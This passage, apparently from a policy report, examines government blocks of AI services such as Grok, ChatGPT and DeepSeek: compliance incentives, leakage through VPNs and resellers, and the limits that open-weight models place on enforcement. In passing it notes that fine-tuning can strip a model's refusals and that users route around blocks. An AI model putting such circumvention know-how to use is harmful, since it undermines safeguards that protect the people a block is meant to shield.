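| Grok, Philippines | Cybercrime and child-protection laws | Network block | From January 16, 2026; end date disputed | Promise to remove image-editing tools | Authorities promised to monitor |
| Grok, India | IT Act and IT Rules | Notice and threat to immunity; no block | 72-hour deadline from January 2, 2026 | About 3,500 posts blocked, more than 600 accounts deleted | Figures came from officials |
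| Grok, Brazil | Data protection and consumer law | Recommendation, then orders; no block | From January 20, 2026 | Posts removed and accounts suspended, according to X | Yes; officials could still produce the images |

The states that blocked Grok got somewhat stronger commitments from X than India and Brazil did at first. X promised them future safeguards, while its early responses to India and Brazil mostly concerned deleting old posts. But there is little sign that Grok became safer in the blocking states than elsewhere. X announced its main restrictions publicly, not as part of an agreement with any of those states, and the restrictions also applied in countries that had not blocked Grok.

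Brazilian officials are the only ones known to have found the safeguards inadequate, and Brazil had not blocked Grok. This may be because they had more time. A government that has blocked a popular service is under pressure to restore it, and a letter from the company gives it a reason to do so.

### Why the disputes ended quickly

Blocking seems to have sped up the settlement with OpenAI in Italy. The company met most of the conditions for returning to the Italian market in 17 days, then took months over the two measures that were not conditions for its return. But those later measures were also harder, since a media campaign costs more than a web form and needed the Garante's approval. Even among the first seven measures, OpenAI delivered the easier ones and fell short on the correction tool and the age gate. This pattern fits the theory that how hard the demands were to meet mattered at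 least as much as the ban.

The revenue at stake in Italy was too small to explain OpenAI's cooperation. In March 2023, ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy and, by outside estimates, about 100 million worldwide. If Italy's share of OpenAI's revenue matched its share of users, OpenAI earned about $18.5 million there in 2023 and lost about $1.5 million because of the ban. In the compliance condition, *R* was low, but *C* was probably even lower.

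OpenAI also had to consider the rest of the EU, where the GDPR applies and any national authority could have issued the same order on the same grounds. On April 13, 2023, two days after the Garante listed its conditions, the EU's data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI offered its new opt-out form to all European users, not only Italians. By settling with the Garante, OpenAI could hope to satisfy the other authorities too. A provider normally fears the precedent it sets by complying, but that precedent becomes a reason to comply when other countries already have the same law.

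DeepSeek's record makes how hard the demands are to meet look even more important. Within six months, DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea, denied Italy's authority and ignored Berlin. South Korea let it keep sending data to China as long as it told users and let them refuse. Berlin wanted the transfers to stop unless DeepSeek could guarantee protection against the Chinese state, which no Chinese company can easily do. To satisfy Kamp and stay in Germany, DeepSeek would probably have had to store and process Germans' data outside China.

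South Korea also handled DeepSeek differently from Italy. It recommended a suspension and explained how the suspension would end, while Italy imposed an indefinite ban after one day's exchange of letters. That difference may have mattered too, but Berlin had offered DeepSeek clear options and nearly two months to choose among them, without result.

The blocks alone can't be credited for X's restrictions on Grok, because many other governments were also applying pressure. Britain's regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on January 12, and California's attorney general opened one of xAI on January 14, the day X announced its main restrictions. The European Commission followed on January 26. X had already begun to limit the feature before any country blocked Grok. The demand was also easy to meet, because few advertisers or business customers wanted a tool for digitally undressing strangers,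 and almost every country objected to the same thing.

The blocks cannot have done xAI much direct harm, since they lasted about three weeks at most and left Grok available on X. They may still have helped by showing that governments would act and by making a wider block on X more believable.

These cases give little support to the idea that AI companies are especially easy to force into compliance by blocking them. They are consistent with the compliance condition, since the companies obeyed when the demand cost little to meet and other governments were likely to make it too. No state has yet used a block to demand something expensive that other countries do not want, such as retraining a model to avoid one government's forbidden subjects. A provider facing that demand would have much more reason to wait and see how long the block lasted.

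## What VPNs and resellers do to a block

A provider can outlast a block more easily if its users keep getting in, whether through a VPN or by buying access from a reseller. A surge in VPN downloads doesn't prove that a block has failed, because it doesn't show how many people gave up or whether those who got through were paying customers.

The most useful measurements come from Brazil, where researchers counted posts on X before and during its suspension, and from Italy, where economists studied software developers who lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks.

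### How much of X's use the Brazilian block stopped

Volunteers' tests show that Brazilian access providers carried out the block. In *Brazil blocked Twitter/X*, Yachmeneva used OONI's measurements from 26 networks and found that X stayed inaccessible from August 31, 2024 until October 11, three days after Moraes lifted the suspension. People who kept posting from Brazil therefore mostly had to get around the block, except customers of Starlink, which at first refused to apply it.

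The best figure for the period before the block covers only political posts. According to FGV Comunicação Rio's *Após queda no volume de postagens, debate político no X*, a study from a Brazilian university, X carried an average of 616,000 posts a day about Brazilian politics in the month before the suspension. From August 31 to September 7, the average was 140,000. The share of posting that stopped was therefore

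1 − 140,000 / 616,000 ≈ 77%

The result depends little on the choice of baseline. The fall is 80% when measured against the January to August average of 695,800 posts a day.

The block probably stopped a larger share of ordinary use than of political posting. People who argue about politics online are more determined than people who check football scores, and some of Bolsonaro's supporters treated posting on X as a protest in itself. Brazilians abroad could also keep posting without a VPN. But the count misses people who used a VPN only to read, and it covers just the first week, before users had much time to adapt.

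A second count covers posts on all subjects but has no figure from before the block. Ortutay reported that the analysis company Bites counted 939,000 posts from Brazil on Tuesday, September 17. The next day, when X's move to Cloudflare let some users back in, the count passed 2 million by late afternoon. So the block had cut posting from Brazil by at least half. The true reduction was probably larger, because the day wasn't over and many users still had no access, although some of Wednesday's posts were from people celebrating their return.

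If all posting had fallen by the same 77% as political posting, Bites would have counted about 4.1 million posts a day before the suspension. This is only an extrapolation, but it is consistent with a count of 2 million on an unfinished day of partial access.

Reports of VPN demand are much weaker evidence of the scale of the leak. TweakTown's *VPNs surge in Brazil following X ban* cites researchers who found that VPN use rose by 469% on the first day and by 1,600% as of August 31. A 1,600% rise is 17 times the normal level, but the normal level is unknown. If 1% of Brazilians used a VPN before the ban, 17% did afterward, but if only 0.1% did, the share rose to 1.7%. TechRadar's *How using a Brazil VPN became an act of protest against censorship* reports that VPN use also rose outside the country, so some of the demand may not have come from Brazilians trying to reach X.

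Many people moved to Bluesky instead. It had about 6.2 million users worldwide before the ban and gained 2 million more within days, equal to roughly a tenth of X's Brazilian users, according to Meyer (2024) in *Millions of new users flock to Bluesky*. Reuters Institute's *X has been blocked in Brazil. Does it matter for journalism?* gives a later company figure of 2.6 million new users since the start of September, 85% of them in Brazil. It also reports that the news outlet Agência Pública lost access to 270,000 followers on X and had gained only 13,000 on Bluesky, though its editor said readers there responded more.

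Most of these new users don't seem to have stayed. In *The Rise of Bluesky*, Seckin, Silva and colleagues (2025) compared users' activity on the network by when they joined. Those who arrived during the Brazilian ban were very active at first but then became less so, and the researchers think most of them went back to X after October 8. But in the month after X returned, political posts there averaged 482,000 a day, 22% fewer than in the month before the suspension. They rose again only when a series of political events gave people more to discuss.

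The block removed most of X's activity in Brazil while it lasted and did modest damage afterward. A chatbot might recover less well because its users have no followers to come back to.

### What Italian developers lost without ChatGPT

Nobody has published a similar count of ChatGPT conversations in Italy during the 2023 ban. Economists instead looked at whether likely ChatGPT users got less done. They chose software developers because GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, publicly records what its users do and when.

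Three studies used a difference-in-differences design to compare Italian developers with developers in nearby countries that still had ChatGPT. If both groups followed the same trend before the ban and only the Italians changed afterward, the ban is a likely cause.

Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first results in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), less than three weeks after the ban began. They followed about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France. The chance that an Italian developer published a release, a packaged version of a program that others can install, fell by around 50% in the first two business days, then recovered. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organization on their profile. Broader measures, such as the number of code changes, showed no significant effect.

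The 50% figure also rests on very few events. About 960 of the Italians listed an organization, and such users had a 2.4% chance of publishing a release on a given day. That comes to about 46 releases over two days, so a 50% drop means about 23 fewer releases.

The same study looked for signs that Italians were getting around the ban. It used data on other EU countries to estimate what Italians would have done without the ban. On April 3, the first working day after the ban began, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above that estimate, on a scale where Google sets each country's peak for the period at 100. The increase averaged about 21 points over the week and had mostly faded three days later. Use of Tor, a free network that hides where its users are, barely changed through its ordinary entry points but rose 9% to 10% through unlisted ones, which are harder for websites to recognize.

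This pattern fits people searching for a way around the ban and finding one within days. But searches show only that people were interested, not that they reached ChatGPT, and some who stopped searching may have given up.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and examined the four working days before the ban and the four after. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, although Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and tasks attached to a project. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. The authors suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these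 developers faulty code that they struggled to correct.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, found a different result. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole ban and the four weeks after it, and counted new projects, code changes and requests to merge code. Italian output was 8.7% lower in the first week of the ban and 6.4% lower over the full four-week ban, and it returned to normal once ChatGPT came back.

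| Study | Users | Period after the ban began | Measure | Overall result | Less experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | About 8,200 | Two business days, then three more | Whether a user published a release that day | Down about 50% for two days, among users with an organization | Drop concentrated among users with few followers |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | More than 36,000 | Four working days | Whether a user recorded any output that day | No significant change | More likely to record output |
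| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | The four-week ban and four weeks after | Number of contributions per week | Down 8.7% in the first week, 6.4% over the ban | Down 15.2% |

### Why the studies disagree

The length of the studies explains only part of the disagreement, because the 2024 and 2025 papers differ even on the first week. How they measured output probably matters more. If a developer makes six code changes in a day instead of eight, the 2025 measure falls by a quarter, but the 2024 measure stays the same because it records only whether there was any output.

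The opposite results for beginners are harder to reconcile. The 2024 paper counted anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017 as less experienced, which includes people with six years on the site. The 2025 paper's novices were the quarter of users who had joined most recently. The newest developers may have depended on ChatGPT while those with a few years' practice worked better without it, but neither study tested this.

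The 2025 paper is more useful for judging a block that lasts for weeks, because it measures output over the whole ban. Its estimates vary by week, with output about 8% lower in the first week, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The estimates for the second and third weeks are too small to distinguish from chance.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs had little influence on their results, because the effect in the first week was close to the effect over the full ban. They assume that few people had started using VPNs in that week. But search interest in VPNs peaked on that week's first working day, which is evidence against the assumption. The effect was also larger in the first week than over the whole ban, as one would expect if some developers were regaining access.

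The papers even disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use during the ban. The 2024 paper states that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues write that Bard launched in Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, both after the ban. If they are right, developers had far fewer substitutes than they do now. A similar ban today would probably disrupt their work less, because they could switch to another company's chatbot or an open model, but the blocked provider would lose more customers.

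None of the three studies had data on who used ChatGPT, so none can show what share of its use the ban stopped. A fall of around 6% in developers' public coding could mean that a few heavy users did much less or that many users did slightly less. The studies are more informative about the endurance condition. A fall of that size for a month matters, but few governments would lift a block because of it.

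### What states have done about VPNs

Brazil threatened users with a fine of R$50,000 a day for breaking the order. The bar association disputed the fine's legality, and the threat did not prevent the surge in VPN demand. During the first week of the block, an average of 82,000 profiles a day still posted about politics on X, according to FGV Comunicação Rio. If all of them belonged to people in Brazil who were breaking the order, the fines would have totaled R$4.1 billion a day. By September 19, Ortutay had found no reports that anyone had been fined.

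The fine may still have deterred people who never tried a VPN, but its effect can't be separated from the inconvenience of installing one. Courts cannot realistically fine tens of thousands of people an amount that would bankrupt most households, and the threat will probably deter fewer people once users notice that nobody is paying. A smaller fine for organizations that openly use the blocked service would be easier to enforce, because their accounts and posts identify them.

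Russia has put more pressure on the VPN companies. A 2017 law required them to block the same sites that Russian access providers had to block. When Roskomnadzor demanded in 2019 that ten VPN services connect to its list of banned sites, only the Russian company Kaspersky agreed. The others had few assets in Russia and sold a product whose purpose was to get around such lists, so they had more to lose by obeying than by leaving.

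Russia then made VPNs harder to find. In March 2024 it banned the promotion of tools for getting around blocks, and that July, Apple removed VPN apps from its Russian store at Roskomnadzor's request. Since September 2025, Russians can also be fined for deliberately searching for material on the state's extremist list, including through a VPN. The state uses inspection equipment to identify common VPN connections by their traffic patterns and cut them off.

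These measures force users to keep replacing VPNs that stop working, but they have not stopped people from getting around the block. Telegram works in Russia only through a VPN, yet by October 2026 its audience was larger than the previous year's, according to one set of figures. Those users had years of conversations and channels on Telegram to return to. People may be less willing to keep replacing VPNs for a chatbot that has close substitutes.

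Filtering VPNs also disrupts legitimate use. Companies use VPNs to connect staff to office networks, and filtering equipment cannot easily distinguish an employee working from home from someone opening a banned app. A state can exempt registered business VPNs, but then it has to maintain the register and check that nobody is sharing the connections.

In April 2022, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered VPN companies to record customers' names, addresses, contact details and assigned IP addresses, and to keep the records for at least five years. The agency wanted the data for investigating cybercrime, not for enforcing blocks. ExpressVPN, Surfshark, NordVPN and Proton VPN removed their servers from India rather than comply, and several continued to offer Indian IP addresses from servers in other countries.

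The rule would have done little to enforce a block even if the companies had stayed, because someone trying to reach a service that India has blocked needs a server outside India, where Indian access providers' filters don't apply. The rule also drove out equipment that the government could have inspected or seized. A state that wants VPN companies to help enforce a block needs the power to take away something they value, such as their place in the local app stores or their ability to accept local payments.

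### Why a provider can exclude users better than a network can

A VPN hides a user's destination from the access provider, but the AI provider still sees an account, often with a phone number, a payment card, a billing address and a history of use.

However, a provider's checks work only as well as it designs them. In ChatGPT's early days, users needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. OpenAI did not permit China or Russia, and China also blocked the service. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether these restrictions kept scientists from using ChatGPT.

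Researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release and trained a program to tell the two versions apart, partly by words ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". They ran the program on about 340,000 preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them. By August 2023, about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in the countries where OpenAI restricted access. More than 80% of the preprints from those countries came from China, where use was generally highest. The gap opened before the first major Chinese chatbot became available to the public, so domestic models don't explain it.

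Scientists who write in a second language have more reason to want help, which could have raised use in China despite the restriction. The researchers therefore compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found more use where OpenAI had restricted access. They conclude that the restrictions failed in science and possibly elsewhere.

The finding about science is convincing, but it may not extend far beyond science. Polishing an abstract takes a few minutes, and a laboratory can share one account. A business that wants to send millions of requests a month needs its own account, a payment method and some assurance that the service will continue. In 2023, OpenAI also checked mainly at sign-up, so an account that passed could stay in use. It began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries more actively in July 2024.

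Continuing checks on existing accounts appear to do more than blocking a website. By November 2026, Anthropic had reportedly cut off up to 90% of its Russian accounts. That figure is an upper limit, and some of those customers will have opened new accounts or gone to a reseller. Still, users who lose an account also lose their saved work and any subscription they have already paid for, which is a bigger setback than having to turn on a VPN to load a website.

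A host state can use this advantage only if the provider cooperates, for instance by withdrawing a service or switching off a feature in the country. The authority should then specify which checks the provider has to make. If the order says only that the service must be unavailable to local internet addresses, the provider can comply fully and still keep most of its determined users.

More thorough checks have drawbacks. A provider that asks everyone who might be in the country for identity documents collects sensitive data on many people who aren't, and it will wrongly exclude some travelers and emigrants. Checking the payment card's country is less intrusive, but it doesn't work for free accounts. If a feature causes serious harm, the authority could require an identity check for that feature alone.

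### What resellers add

Unlike a VPN, a reseller lets customers pay in local currency with a local card and use the service without an account with the provider. The provider sees one business customer, perhaps registered in a third country, that sends a large number of requests. To tell the reseller apart from an ordinary software company, the provider has to examine who the reseller's users are.

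In Russia, where both payment and access are difficult, the grey market in foreign AI services has reportedly reached 100 to 150 million rubles a month. At 80 rubles to the dollar, that is $1.3 million to $1.9 million a month, or $15 million to $23 million a year. If a typical customer pays 2,500 rubles a month, the market serves 40,000 to 60,000 customers.

By this estimate, many users evade the rules, but they bring in very little money for a large provider. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $23 million in about four hours, and the resellers keep part of what their customers pay. The estimate may miss informal sharing among friends and colleagues. Even if the true figure were several times higher, sales through resellers would not replace the revenue from a large open market.

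Resellers are also easier for the host state to reach than the provider. They have to advertise to local customers and collect local payments, so the state can find them through marketplaces and banks. China took action against resellers in August 2026. The Chinese government and American providers such as Anthropic both want to stop resellers there, so the provider can cut off a reseller's supply and the government can cut off its customers.

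A defiant provider gains by not looking closely at where its business customers sell, because every sale by a reseller brings it some of the revenue that the block was meant to stop. The authority should therefore address resellers in the original order. It can prohibit the sale of access to the blocked model under any name, and tell payment companies to close the accounts of firms that continue.

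Russia has been less strict about foreign models than its record with platforms would suggest. While preparing its 2026 AI law, it dropped a plan to ban them. The endurance condition may explain this, since Russian companies and programmers use these models and a ban would have hurt them directly. A state that tolerates a grey market gets some of the benefit of foreign AI without approving it. It also gives up leverage over providers, because a provider that officially has no customers in a country has little to lose from being blocked there.

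### What a leaky block still costs the provider

If a fifth of use continues despite a block, the provider could keep more or less than a fifth of its revenue from that country, depending on who gets around the block.

Casual users are the easiest to stop. Most Brazilians who posted on X stopped when it was blocked, even though VPNs were widely available, so a little inconvenience was enough to deter them. Casual chatbot users mostly have free accounts, so losing them costs the provider little at first. Losing them matters more over time, because they might later have subscribed or seen advertisements, and they may get used to a competitor instead.

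Subscribers have more reason than free users to get around a block, since they use the service more and have already paid. A network block alone can therefore look effective in usage figures while much of the consumer revenue continues. Stopping payments cuts off that revenue, except from subscribers who have a foreign card or use a reseller.

Businesses are the users least likely to evade a block openly. Kreitmeir and Raschky noted in 2024 that many organizations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. A bank, with its auditors, license and legal department, would be reckless to build its customer service on a model that a court has banned. But a network block doesn't by itself make a company's use unlawful, so the state has to prohibit business use explicitly.

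The hypothetical provider from earlier earned $500 million a year from consumers in the host state and $500 million from businesses. Obeying the order would cost it $550 million if ten other countries copied the demand, and the state could collect $20 million in fines. The percentages below are assumptions chosen to show how much each measure could add.

| Measures in force | Consumer revenue stopped | Business revenue stopped | Cost of refusing for a year, with fines |
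|---|---|---|---|
| Network block, with many subscribers using VPNs | 40% | 30% | $370 million |
| Network block, with fewer subscribers using VPNs | 60% | 30% | $470 million |
| Network block and payment restrictions | 80% | 30% | $570 million |
| Network block, payment restrictions and a ban on business use | 80% | 80% | $820 million |

With a network block alone, refusing is cheaper for the provider than obeying in both cases, and better filtering of VPNs doesn't change that. Payment restrictions shift the comparison slightly in favor of obeying, and the ban on business use shifts it decisively. If resellers then won back a tenth of the lost consumer revenue, the provider would recover at most $40 million, which wouldn't change its decision. An authority with limited staff would therefore gain more from instructing banks and licensed companies than from pursuing VPNs.

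If the state mainly wants to stop a harm, it matters more which users get past the block. Someone determined to make fake nude pictures of a classmate may also be the most likely to install a VPN, so the block could remove most of the provider's revenue and still miss the users who cause the damage.

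## What open weights do to a block

VPN users and resellers' customers still depend on the provider's servers, so the provider can shut them out. A person who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't need those servers. The weights are files of numbers that free software can run as a chatbot on the person's own machine. There is no account to close, and no request passes through an access provider that could filter it.

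### Why nobody can recall published weights

Suppose a court orders a developer to withdraw an open model that explains how to make weapons. The developer can delete the files from its own page and stop running the model on its servers, but it can't delete copies that other people have downloaded. It usually doesn't know who has them, because the model runs without contacting the developer. So people would still be using the model even if the developer fully complied.

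In August 2024, the American company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face without any court order. Other users had kept copies and put them back on the same platform.

People who hold the weights can also change them. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026), an article from Chinese state media, explains that users can fine-tune a downloaded model, or train it further for a specific task. Fine-tuning can improve a model's Thai, but it can also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. It produces a new file, often with a new name, so a filter that searches for the original file will miss it.

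Republishing is often lawful too. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model carries the MIT license (Brand and Lambert, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, 2026), which lets anyone copy, change and sell the material as long as they keep the license notice with it. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news summary of a Hugging Face report.

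### Who can run which model

Owning a copy is useful only to someone with a machine that can hold it. The memory a model needs is roughly

number of parameters × bytes per parameter

so 671 billion parameters at one byte each need about 671 gigabytes. Developers often train models at two bytes per parameter. Users can compress the weights to one byte or half a byte, usually at some cost in accuracy.

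Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the strongest open models of late 2026. Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face on November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) calculates that the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each and 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 44 of them just to hold the smaller version.

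Kimi uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text it processes. This makes it faster but not much easier to store, because different fragments need different parameters and the machine normally has to keep all of them in memory. An owner could leave most of them on an ordinary disk and load them as needed, but the answers would come very slowly.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at two bytes | At one byte | At half a byte | Smallest practical machine |
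|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Several data-center servers |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 1,104 GB | 552 GB | 276 GB | One data-center server |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super | 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB | A laptop or desktop with unusually large memory |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | A consumer graphics card |

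The table covers only the weights, and a long conversation needs several more gigabytes. Qwen3.8-27B at one byte per parameter would leave about 5 gigabytes free on the RTX 5090, which is enough for ordinary use. A household can run Qwen, and an enthusiast with an expensive laptop can run Nemotron. A university or a medium-sized company could buy a server for DeepSeek's model. Almost everyone who wants Kimi has to use a hosted service, and a state may be able to enforce its law against the company that hosts it.

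Download figures suggest that few people run the largest models themselves. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with more than 100 billion parameters account for only 1% of downloads, while those with fewer than a billion account for 83%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). The figures don't show that many people run chatbots at home, because many of the small models sort or search text instead of chatting.

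Some harms need only a small model. Someone who wants to make fake nude pictures doesn't need Grok or anything close to the best model available. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about a billion parameters, or 2 gigabytes at two bytes each, and fits on an ordinary gaming laptop.

### How far open models trail closed ones

On December 3, 2026, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, which are available only through their developers' services or partners. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap as the time an open model took to reach a score a closed model had already achieved. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, and the Hugging Face report gives a range of two to five months.

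The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the task. It is small in software engineering, where two open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, each solved 69% of the tasks on a test called DeepSWE, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the top model. GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task, while Claude cost $13.41. But on a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, 凤凰网 reports.

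Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. A developer can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on a customer's own work.

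A company that uses a chatbot to answer customers' emails would hardly notice a delay of either length, but a laboratory that depends on the best model for research would. Users like the laboratory therefore have much more reason to complain when a state blocks a closed provider.

### How open models change a state's leverage

Open weights affect disputes with developers that have published their models and also disputes with developers that have kept theirs closed.

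If the state blocks the app and API of an open-weight developer, people who run the model themselves lose nothing, and the developer earned nothing from them. Customers of its hosted service can move to another company that runs the same weights, which costs the developer money. Hosting can be very profitable, and Brand and Lambert cite estimates that DeepSeek has a gross margin of up to 90%. But even if the loss persuades the developer to add a filter, the filter covers only its own service and later versions of the model, so the state gains less than it would from a closed provider.

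When a state blocks a closed provider, users can switch to open models. Like any easy substitute, open models make the block easier for the state to sustain and can make refusal more expensive for the provider. In the earlier hypothetical case, a year's refusal cost the provider $450 million in revenue and $20 million in fines, while obeying cost $550 million. If customers who brought in 40% of the lost revenue move to open models and never return, the provider loses another $180 million in the year after the block ends. Refusal then costs $650 million over two years, and obeying becomes cheaper.

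This works only if the block causes customers to leave. If they were going to switch anyway because open models are cheaper, the provider can't keep them by obeying. The effect also fades as the block goes on, because customers who have moved to an open model have little reason to switch back.

Substitution can also defeat the purpose of an order. A closed provider can filter requests, keep records and suspend accounts. If its users switch to a model on their own machines, the authority faces thousands of people with no filter instead of one company that was refusing a single demand. An open model can be dangerous even if it is months behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, but also reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

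### Russian firms and Chinese models

Russia has the clearest recent signs of businesses making this switch, although American providers withdrew their own services there. From mid-November 2026, Anthropic refused service to organizations registered in Russia, even if their staff connected from a permitted country. Not every affected account lost access at once, because Anthropic asked some users to prove their identity. Ivan Kopylov of MWS AI, a Russian AI company, estimated in ComNews' *До 90% владельцев аккаунтов Claude из России могли потерять доступ к сервису* (2026) that fewer than 5% of those users passed.

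On Kodik, a Russian platform that offers several models, the share of requests going to Chinese models rose from 15.4% in May to 38% in November. Most of that period came before Anthropic's new rule, so the rule can't explain much of the rise. Price is one likely cause, since DeepSeek's API costs several times less than Claude's. Another is fear of being cut off. Aleksandr Danilov, who runs the automation company Nodul, said firms don't want to build on technology that a political decision could take away at any moment.

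Kopylov added that more than half of his company's contacts planned to increase their use of open Chinese models within three months and were already preparing the hardware. All these people sell AI services in Russia and benefit from saying that demand is shifting to what they sell. The Kodik figures also count requests to Chinese models however the customer reaches them, so they don't show how many firms run the weights themselves and how many have only switched from another foreign provider to a Chinese company's API.

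### DeepSeek: a restricted app and available weights

The measures that Italy, South Korea and Berlin took against DeepSeek's app in 2025 did not restrict the company's model weights. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on their own clouds in the same week as the Italian ban. DeepSeek kept publishing weights, and in October 2026 anyone could download V4.1 Flash from Hugging Face. The company also released the software it uses to run its models efficiently, which Brand and Lambert expect other hosts to adopt quickly.

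The European authorities objected mainly to how DeepSeek handled people's data, especially sending it to China. A German hospital that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own server sends nothing to China. Users who moved from the app to a local copy or a European host resolved the regulators' main objection, so their continued use of the model does not show that the restrictions failed. The case is a poor test of an order about a model's answers, because all of those copies would have kept producing any answer Berlin objected to.

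### Whom a state can still order

#### Model repositories

An order requiring a repository such as Hugging Face to take down a single model's page is precise because it affects nothing else. Removing a few well-known pages would also stop many casual users from finding a model, since 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻.

Blocking the whole repository is much cruder, because Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models. China blocked the site in 2023, making it unreachable from the mainland without a VPN. But Chinese developers already had ModelScope, a repository run by Alibaba, and others set up mirrors of Hugging Face. China went on to become the leading producer of open models. People who know what they are looking for can therefore replace a repository easily, and file-sharing networks can distribute weights without a central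 site.

#### Cloud and inference hosts

Inference hosts are companies that run open models on their own hardware and charge per request. They matter most for models like Kimi, which few customers can run themselves. A state can order a host to switch off one model for local customers, as it could with a closed model on a shared cloud.

There is little precedent for directing a blocking order at a cloud company. Neither Italy nor Berlin did so in its measures against DeepSeek. Customers can also switch hosts easily, since they can get the same weights from a competitor by opening a new account and changing an address in their software. An order to one host will therefore mostly move business to the others. The authority should address its order to all hosts that serve the country and have payment companies refuse to process payments to foreign hosts that ignore it. Large cloud companies would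 probably comply, since one model is a small part of their sales.

#### Companies that deploy the model

The United States has the most developed precedent for orders to deployers, the organizations that use a model in their work or build it into products. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the official notice.

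That wording reaches much further than an order against an app. In early 2025, Virginia's governor prohibited state employees and contractors from using "the DeepSeek AI application, or any other application developed by DeepSeek" on state equipment or wireless networks (Governor of Virginia, *EO 46*). Virginia's order seems to allow another company's product that runs DeepSeek's weights, because DeepSeek did not develop the product.

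DHS relied partly on the same worry about data as the Europeans, but a copy of the model on an American server doesn't raise that worry. To justify going further, DHS said the models themselves might contain malware or other security flaws. An authority that wants to cover every copy of a model needs an argument about the weights, not only about the company's servers.

The order's breadth makes it hard to apply. Brand and Lambert ask whether it covers fine-tuned versions, or models trained on DeepSeek's output, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Many models could be affected, since most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to the Hugging Face figures. An agency may not know which model its supplier uses, and *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026)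 calls tracking third-party products a major challenge. A drafter could solve part of this by requiring suppliers to name the model they started from and stating whether the order covers derivatives.

The timing caused a further problem. The signed order is dated July 24, 2026, although Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, gives June 26. DHS did not publish the order until October 20. Agencies had 60 days from issuance to ask for an exception. If that period began on July 24, it ended four weeks before most suppliers could read the order.

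People can switch to a foreign host more easily than to a foreign deployer. A patient, for example, won't go abroad for care because the local hospital has stopped using a certain model. But the DHS order doesn't cover private computers or personal use, and neither would an order to hospitals or banks.

#### The developer's next release

A developer controls its weights completely until it publishes them. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24 and released the weights twelve days later. During those twelve days, an authority could have asked for a change that would reach every copy. It would have needed to know what change to request and have someone to ask. The EU may have no one to ask where the AI Act's open-source exception applies.

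Developers sometimes exclude a region from new releases. In September 2024, Meta released the versions of its Llama 3.2 model that can read images under a license that denied rights to people and companies based in the EU. Meta chose to do this after complaining about European regulation. A license like this deters a bank that has its lawyers check the terms, but it doesn't stop a student from downloading a copy that someone else has posted.

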